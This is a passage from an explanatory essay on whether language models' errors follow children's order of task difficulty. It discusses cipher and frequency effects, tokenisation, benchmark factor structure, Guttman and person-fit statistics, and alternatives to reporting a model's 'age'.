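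The match is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers counted a skill as learned once a model scored above 55%, where guessing scores 50%. A model could also pass many items by a shortcut. In "the cat of the lady is hungry", the verb agrees with "cat", but a model can choose the right verb by matching it to "lady", the nearer noun. The shortcut fails if the sentence has "ladies" instead. On relative clauses, the small models did no better than chance when the nearer noun was misleading. A larger GPT-2, trained on about 220 times as much text, scored above 75% on such sentences.

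The lack of a timetable can't be the whole explanation, because a common order can appear without one. The work that followed MathCAMPS found much the same for school mathematics. Evanson and colleagues suggest that the order in grammar may arise because simple sentences are more common in text than nested ones, or because they take fewer operations to process, but their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

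### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Other researchers have varied how common a task is while keeping its difficulty about the same. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 pairs of tasks in which one version is much more common on the internet than the other:

| Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message by shifting each letter back 3 places | 76% | Shift each letter back 2 places | 2% |
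| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

Shifting by three is common because Julius Caesar used that cipher, and the first formula is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. GPT-4 also decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one. Anyone who can shift letters by one and by three can shift them by two, so no human order of difficulty would predict these results.

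Sorting numbers served as a check, because mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 did about equally well at both (82% for ascending and 80% for descending).

The answer matters as well as the task. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences whose words the researchers had replaced and shuffled. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

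P(answer | message) is proportional to P(message | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose the model decodes imperfectly, so that the coded message fits the right answer only nine times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 20 times as common in text, the model gives it about 2.2 times (20/9) the probability of the right one. A perfect decoder would rule out the wrong answer, however common it was. In one case with a shift of 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

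One result does not fit this explanation. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have had a different mix of shifts.

GPT-4 also had to answer without working through the steps. McCoy and colleagues' follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, did almost as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On acronyms it scored almost 100% on both versions, but it needed far more reasoning for the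 rare one.

More recent models also do much worse when a task is unfamiliar. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five obscure languages, which have between 340 and 60,000 times fewer projects than Python on the software site GitHub. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, even with full documentation, several attempts, and error messages to learn from.

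These languages are hard partly because they are rare, but also because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. A skilled human programmer would also struggle with them at first.

Frequency in text can explain why models follow the children's order on some tasks but not others. Simple sentences and small sums come early in childhood and are also common in text, so the two orders match. The orders differ when an easy task is rare in text, such as giving the second letter of each word in a list.

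### Text in tokens and pictures in patches

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The word "strawberry" might become one number for "straw" and another for "berry". A child counting the r's can look at each letter, but the model must have learned which letters each number stands for. This may be why GPT-4o, in the tests by Malek and colleagues, almost never correctly counted how many times a letter appeared in a short paragraph.

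Tokens make letter counting harder, but they don't hide the letters completely. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, it got 99.9% right. So the difficulty may lie in finding and adding up many letters without writing them down. The reasoning model o1 also works with tokens, and it had no trouble with the same paragraphs.

Some counting errors have another cause. Given a string of 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that is much more common in text.

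Many models cut pictures into small squares, called patches. Wang and colleagues suggest that this breaks up continuous lines, so a model tracing a path can jump to another line at a crossing. A child doesn't have to rejoin the line from separate squares. If a picture were 64 patches wide and a model linked each patch on a line to the right neighbour 99% of the time, it would follow the line across the whole picture only about 53% of the time (0.99^64).

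Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and patches alone don't explain all the results. On BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed most of the lines through crossings, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed none. Both models probably use patches, so the difference probably has another cause. On KidVis, GPT-5 did much better at visual memory than at tracking, although it received the pictures in the same form for both tasks.

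### Answers that software can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, and the training makes whatever led to a good answer more likely. This takes the least work when software can mark the answers. A program can compare a number with the answer key or run a piece of code, but it can't easily judge whether a joke is kind.

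Developers can greatly improve a model's mathematics and programming without a matching gain in its other abilities. A school does something similar when it coaches pupils for an exam, but the pupils still practise seeing, moving and talking for the rest of the day.

The best evidence from the tests above comes from o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems and which did far better than GPT-4 on ciphers and acronyms. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI has not published the details of how it built o1, and the two models may differ in other ways. The Korean exam results provide similar evidence, since examinees' error rates predicted the models' accuracy less well when the models reasoned.

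Easy checking doesn't explain why visual puzzles lagged behind, though, because a count of the blocks in a stack is as easy to check as a sum. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their small model on picture puzzles, it improved only slightly.

What developers choose to train probably matters as much as what they can mark. Sharma and Chopra argue that a company has no commercial reason to train a model on their obscure languages, because almost nobody uses them. The same may have been true of children's line puzzles until a benchmark drew attention to them.

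### Skills that people seldom write down

Babies can tell shapes apart, follow moving objects and judge depth before they learn to speak. Chen and colleagues cite research in which infants aged three to four months expected a hidden object to still exist. Hardly anyone writes down facts this basic, because every reader knows them. For example, a recipe includes the oven temperature but not the fact that the cake still exists after the oven door closes.

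Even older children often solve visual puzzles without words. They run a pencil through a maze or circle the odd one out. A model that answers in text has to describe the path or the object, and the description may lose information.

To test this, Chen and colleagues rewrote 280 of their questions so that a model could answer by drawing on the picture. Image and video generators showed promise on some of the puzzles that were hard for models answering in words, especially tracing lines and spotting small differences, but their solutions were still unreliable. The generators were different models from the ones that answered in words, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one model would improve if it could draw.

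This cause is the hardest to test, because researchers can count how often a cipher appears in text but can't easily count what people leave out. It also predicts failures that don't always occur. If models lacked whatever babies learn by looking, GPT-4o should have struggled to see where one object ends and another begins, but it did about as well as people in the tests by Li and colleagues. Multimodal models also learn from pictures, which show much that nobody put into words, but pictures don't contain what a child gets from pushing a block and watching the tower fall.

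### Whether repairs restore the order

Some of these gaps have closed quickly. The top score on BabyVision rose sharply within months, and scores on the obscure programming languages rose even faster once models had tools.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six models edit files and run their programs in four of the five languages. GPT-5.4, which had previously solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any one language, averaged 99.7%, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3%.

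The strongest models often did this by writing a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code, then correcting the Python until the result worked. When the researchers forbade this method, scores fell by up to 63 percentage points. The tools had mostly let the models turn a rare task into a common one. That is enough for a user who only needs a working program, but a tester who wants to know whether the model can write Brainfuck has to take the tools away.

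Written instructions can help in a similar way. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), models received a written strategy for decoding ciphers and improved most on the shifts that are rare in text, possibly because the strategy spelled out what to do at the end of the alphabet, where the count starts again.

A repaired gap is weak evidence about untested skills. Suppose children master 1,000 simple skills by the age of six, and a model lacks 100 of them. A benchmark covers 20 of those 100, and the developers train the model until it passes them all. The benchmark now shows no gaps, but the model still lacks 80 of the 1,000 skills, so its failure rate on simple skills has dropped only from 10% to 8%.

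The training might also carry over to some of the other 80. The results for o1 suggest this can happen, because OpenAI is unlikely to have drilled it on the second letters of words. Learning to work step by step probably helped with many rare tasks. Training on picture puzzles carried over less well. The small model that Chen and colleagues trained got worse at connecting lines.

So far, repairs have improved performance on more than the exact items tested, but testers still can't assume that a repaired model will pass other easy items. To find out how far a repair extends, a tester needs easy items the developers have never seen, preferably ones that children have also answered. If failures have fallen as much on the new items as on the old ones, the training has helped beyond the benchmark. For Bhatia's puzzle, this would mean training the model on boards one move from the solution and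 then testing it on boards five moves away.

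## Whether models have an order of difficulty of their own, and what to report instead of an age

Models that don't follow children's order of difficulty may still share an order of their own, in which the hardest items are the ones most models fail. If models that pass the harder items also pass the easier ones, a developer could report a model's place in this order instead of an age, and readers could work out roughly what it can do. Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing whole benchmarks.

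### A common factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, whereas people's scores on different ability tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor, a hidden quantity that raises or lowers all the scores together, accounted for 66% of the variation among models, compared with the usual 40% to 50% among people.

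Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of items, far more than a person could sit through, so luck had little effect on the scores. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and including one that did might have weakened the factor.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in 77 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores, and three explained about 97%.

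Those models are now old, but newer ones show a common factor too. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (*Overview*). It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the group found that one component captured about half the variation. A much smaller second component separated models good at carrying out tasks on a computer from those better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the computer-task end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

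Mixing old and new models strengthens these correlations, just as mixing four-year-olds with eight-year-olds can produce a strong scale from unrelated items. One benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, but models released within a few months of each other may rank quite differently from one benchmark to the next.

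Epoch AI also considers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may drive all the scores, or developers may work separately on many abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same correlations. But if one ability drives the scores, a model with a high index will probably do well on an untested task too, whereas if developers have to work on each ability separately, it may do badly unless somebody trained it for something similar. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

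### The same factor with the order reversed

A common factor doesn't determine which items are easy. Subtracting 30 points from every model's score on one benchmark would make that benchmark much harder but leave all its correlations unchanged.

A group of models could even have a perfect cumulative order that is the reverse of the children's. Suppose five children and five models take the six imaginary items from the start of this topic, which run from easiest to hardest for children:

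| Total | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100000 | 000001 |
| 2 | 110000 | 000011 |
| 3 | 111000 | 000111 |
| 4 | 111100 | 001111 |
| 5 | 111110 | 011111 |

Loevinger's H is 1 in both groups. Someone who knows the models' order can tell from a model's total of three that it passed the last three items, not the first three. If a tester combines the two groups, each item has five passes from ten respondents, so no order of difficulty is left.

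Real benchmarks show a milder version of this conflict. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add groups of people to Epoch AI's index. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the opposite. No single index can produce both orders of difficulty. For its one-scale version, the lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, much as Binet dropped tasks that didn't suit his scale.

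The order can also change from weaker to stronger models. Epoch AI's index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses this formula, given in the group's *Methodology*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. In the Rasch model all items have the same slope, but here each benchmark has its own. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

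| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that scores 140 on the index does better on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, than on ARC-AGI, but a model that scores 150 does better on ARC-AGI. These benchmarks therefore lack invariant item ordering (the same order of difficulty for every respondent), even though the index describes each model by a single number.

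Like an average, the index can also hide uneven ability. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

### How to test the order with item-level results

A proper test needs a table showing which items each model got right. Stanford University's AIMS Lab publishes several. The one on its page *Humanity's Last Exam* shows whether each of 19 systems correctly answered each of 1,792 questions from that test of expert knowledge. The lab sorts the chart so that the strongest models and the easiest questions are in one corner, much as in Guttman's method.

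A tester could use such a table as follows:

1. Remove rows that don't describe a single working model. One row combines the answers of several models. Two others have no correct answers at all, including one for a version of DeepSeek V3.2, although another version got 24% right. Zeros like these may come from missing or badly marked answers.
2. Order the questions by how many models in one half of the table miss them.
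3. Count the Guttman errors (a failure on an easier question and a pass on a harder one) among the models in the other half, and calculate H. Using separate halves prevents the same answers from both setting the order and confirming it.
4. Check whether pairs of questions change places between weaker and stronger models.
5. Calculate each model's own fit to the order, to find any model that the order doesn't describe.

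The table can't yet be used to estimate H, because only 39% of its cells have an answer. If the gaps were random, about 15% of the rows (0.39 × 0.39), or about three systems, would have answers to both questions in any given pair, which is far too few. The models' averages are also hard to compare, since they may come from different questions. A tester would have to find a smaller set of questions that most of the models had answered, or test the models on the questions they haven't answered.

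Adding more models would help only if they were different enough from each other. The same questions will be hard for ten versions of one model simply because the versions share most of their training.

Even a full table with a high H would cover only expert questions, so a model's place in that order wouldn't show whether it can count coffee mugs in a picture. To find out, the tester would have to add easy questions and give them to the strong models as well as the weak ones.

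### Models that take tests calibrated on people

School tests come with an order of difficulty that researchers have already measured on students. A tester can ask a model to answer the questions as well as it can, or to answer as it predicts a certain student would. Only the first kind of answer is evidence of what the model can do.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 open models, which answered as themselves, on 549 multiple-choice items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress and 504 reading items for learners of English. For each item, they compared the probability a model assigned to the right answer with the share of students who chose it.

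Agreement was highest on the easiest set of reading items for language learners, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some fourth-grade history items the correlations were negative, so the models tended to give the right answer a higher probability when students found the item harder. The models resembled each other far more than they resembled the students. This is some of the best evidence that models share their own order of difficulty, although these models were fairly small and had to choose a letter without working through the question.

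The national assessment gave each grade's items only to students in that grade, so its results can't show whether a model that passes the twelfth-grade items fails fourth-grade items more often than a twelfth-grader would.

A chemistry test from Israel provides a more direct comparison. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, compared 931 high school students with six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot took the 22-question test 20 times. These six questions show some of the largest differences:

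| What the question requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret a partial diagram of particles in a solution (question 6) | 92% | 48% |
| Work from a gas volume to a mass in several steps (question 14) | 83% | 46% |
| Compare gas volumes measured under the same conditions (question 15) | 78% | 37% |
| Apply the conservation of matter to a whole experiment (question 17) | 48% | 98% |
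| Track a concentration through several changes (question 16) | 43% | 92% |
| Identify what is oxidised and what is reduced (question 19) | 37% | 80% |

The students averaged 71% on the test and the chatbots 76%, but the rank correlation between the two groups' pass rates on the 22 questions is only about 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. The students' results therefore give almost no help in predicting which of these questions the chatbots will miss.

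The pooled chatbot figures combine an older and a newer model from each company, and the newer models did much better. The pooled figures also can't show whether the order of difficulty was the same for each chatbot. The chatbots had to give a list of final answers to a whole PDF, which probably made the long calculations harder than they would be in ordinary use.

An earlier study, *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024), used person-fit statistics to catch students who cheat with AI. These statistics measure how well one respondent's answers follow the group's order of difficulty. Strugatski and Alexandron gave the chemistry test and part of a university entrance exam to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They added each chatbot's 20 attempts to the students' results, so about 5% of the respondents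 were AI. On both tests, all four person-fit statistics were significantly worse for every chatbot than for the students.

When AI made up 25% of the respondents, most of these differences disappeared, because there were enough chatbots to influence the order of difficulty the researchers judged them against. A tester who wants to know whether a model fits the students' order should therefore calculate that order from the students' answers alone.

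The 20 attempts aren't 20 separate respondents either. Their agreement is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, has an unusual pattern on this test, but repeated attempts don't add to the number of models tested. The three chatbots also differed significantly from each other on most of the statistics. This weakens the case for a single order of difficulty shared by all models, while Säuberli's results support it. The two studies used different models and subjects, and only the chatbots had to read pictures.

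### Models that imitate other people

A model can follow the human order of difficulty closely when it answers as someone else. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used a survey in which 6,245 Korean adults rated how well they could do 14 digital tasks, such as sending a file, without help. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then answered the same questions in the role of 1,300 invented people whose age, sex, education and region matched the population.

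Song and Hong measured the fit of each item with a statistic called infit. It compares the squared differences between actual and expected answers with the differences the Rasch model predicts. A value of 1 is normal, and a value below 0.70 means the answers are too predictable. The real adults' values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27, while 12 of the 14 items for the imitated adults fell between 0.45 and 0.68.

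The imitated adults therefore followed the human scale more strictly than real adults do. The two exceptions were items about scanning for malware, which the model treated as much harder than people reported. The result depends partly on the analysis, because only seven items were too predictable when the researchers put all 14 on one scale instead of treating computers and phones separately.

The imitation also left out the people with the fewest skills. Among real adults over 60 with little schooling, 86% gave the lowest rating to every computer task, but none of the invented ones did.

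None of this shows that gpt-oss-120b's own digital skills follow the human order of difficulty. The model predicted what a described person would say about sending a file or scanning for malware, and was not asked to do these tasks itself.

Trying out new test questions on students is expensive, so test developers have models imitate students. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models imitate middle school students on 15 fraction problems. When Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was asked to predict a typical student's answers, the resulting order of difficulty had a correlation of 0.24 with the order for 536 real students. The researchers then gave it profiles of individual students, which listed whether each had mastered five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86, and to 0.90 when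 the mix of profiles matched the real students.

Much of the human order of difficulty came from the student profiles given to Gemini. Given a profile of a student who can't borrow in subtraction, Gemini will usually make that student fail the problems that require borrowing. These simulated answers can help a publisher estimate how hard a problem will be for students, but they give no reason to place Gemini itself at any grade.

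### A profile of separate abilities

A developer can report a score for each of several abilities instead of a single age. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a profile in their 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI*. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and mathematics, from a widely used theory of human intelligence. They tested models with tasks adapted from human tests and scored each ability out of ten. A total of 100 would match a well-educated adult.

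GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got all ten points in mathematics and all ten in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. An age or a school grade would hide that gap, which matters to anyone who wants the model to remember last week's work.

The method assumes that abilities that belong together in people also belong together in models. Ilić and Gignac's results give some reason to doubt this. They used the same theory to predict that the 12 tests would form four groups, but found only one group beneath the general factor, and it combined knowledge with reading. A model might therefore get half the points for vision because it reads charts perfectly but can't follow a line. Another problem is that the total of 57 depends on the choice of equal weights, and different profiles can produce the same total.

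Researchers can also derive the abilities from the results. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this after its single index failed to fit both people and models. It estimated four abilities for each model and each of nine human groups, and how much each benchmark depended on each ability. The lab named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and legacy question answering.

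In late August 2026, the best models outperformed every human group, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were probably above the average person but below experts in fluid intelligence. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September, so the fluid intelligence result may already be out of date.

The profile depends heavily on guesswork because only 6% of the possible scores were available. To get a stable answer, the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release of a model probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were below the average person in fluid intelligence.

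Scores for the fourth ability are the least certain. Nobody had run the easy benchmarks that define it on models newer than mid-2024, so the recent models' scores come mainly from the assumption that newer versions improve. This resembles the five years of credit that Terman gave a child for tests the child never took.

### Scales of task demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from the tasks instead of the scores. Its developers described it in the 2025 paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*. The method has four steps:

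1. Write a scale for each of 18 demands that a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject, and describe what a task at each level from 0 to 5 requires.
2. Have a language model rate every item on every scale.
3. Give the items to the model under test and record which it passes.
4. For each demand, find the level at which the model passes half the time, and report that as its ability.

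Suppose a model's ability is 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in spatial reasoning. It will probably fail a packing problem that requires level 3 in both, because its spatial ability is too low. The average of its two abilities would not predict this failure, because it is 3, the level the problem requires.

The scales don't use the pass rates of children or of other models. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that this matters because statistical studies of models disagree about how many abilities there are. Ilić found one general factor, while another group found three. The number depends partly on which tests and models the researchers include.

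In the developers' trials, the ratings predicted with about 88% accuracy whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on a task. How impressive this is depends on how often the models succeed. For a model that passes 80% of the tasks, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time.

ADeLe still relies on a form of the cumulative assumption. On each scale, a model should be more likely to pass an item at level 2 than one at level 4 if their other demands are similar. This assumption can fail. For example, GPT-4 usually decoded cipher messages shifted by three letters but almost never those shifted by two, though any sensible description of the task would put both at the same level. Demand scales can't predict failures caused by something they don't measure, such as rarity in the training text.

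### A single level with a measure of misfit

Many readers will want a single number whatever the alternatives are, and a tester can provide one along with a warning. The tester gives the model every item, including the easiest, and looks up its total in a table of children's results. The tester then counts the Guttman errors and divides that count by the largest number possible for the model's total, which is the number of passes times the number of failures.

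On the six imaginary items, a total of three allows at most 3 × 3 = 9 errors. A child who answers 110100 makes one error, for a misfit of 0.11. A model that answers 000111 makes nine, for a misfit of 1. The report on the child could give only an age level. The report on the model might read, "The total is typical of a seven-year-old, but the model passed the three hardest items and failed the three easiest. The total should not be used to infer which items it passes."

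This method assumes that children's order of difficulty is stable enough to measure departures from it, and that the test is long enough to distinguish those departures from ordinary slips. Strugatski and Alexandron suggest at least 20 items. In their results, the warning would have worked for three chatbots on two real tests.

The main weakness of a misfit score is that it doesn't show which abilities are missing. A parent who learns that a homework helper has a misfit of 0.6 still doesn't know whether it can read a clock. People may also leave out the warning when they repeat the claim, as they did with OpenAI's statement about the limits of o1's "PhD-level" result. A model with a perfect test score has a misfit of zero by definition, even if it would fail easy items that the test didn't include.

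### When an age or grade is still a fair description

An age or grade can describe a model fairly if the test covers one narrow skill, the model takes items at every level, and children have taken the same items under similar conditions. The model's answers must then follow the children's pattern. In an invented example, a publisher writes ten written subtraction problems for each of six grades and gives all 60 to several hundred children in each grade. Two models take the same test:

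| Grade of the problems | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fourth-grader | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 41 |
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 41 |
| Model B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 41 |

"Fourth-grade level" is a fair description of Model A's written subtraction because, as a teacher would expect, the model can do second-grade problems and struggles with sixth-grade ones. The same description would mislead the teacher about Model B, which misses half the first-grade problems.

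A good fit is more likely when a test covers a narrow skill, because the harder problems often contain the easier ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's answers to algebra questions gave an order of difficulty that correlated 0.87 with the students' order. On the chemistry test, which mixed diagrams, concepts and calculations, the correlation was close to zero. But even within single tasks on LEVANTE-bench, the items that were hard for children were often not the ones that were hard for models.

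A model needs to be tested on items at every level, because the starting rules that save time with children by skipping easier items can hide its gaps. It should also attempt each problem several times, so that an occasional slip doesn't look like a missing skill.

The children used for comparison should have been tested recently, and the tester should describe them, since a fourth-grade level in one country or decade may be a third-grade level in another. The report should also name the exact version of the model and any tools it used. With a calculator, Model A would probably get all 60 problems right, and its grade would no longer measure how well it subtracts.
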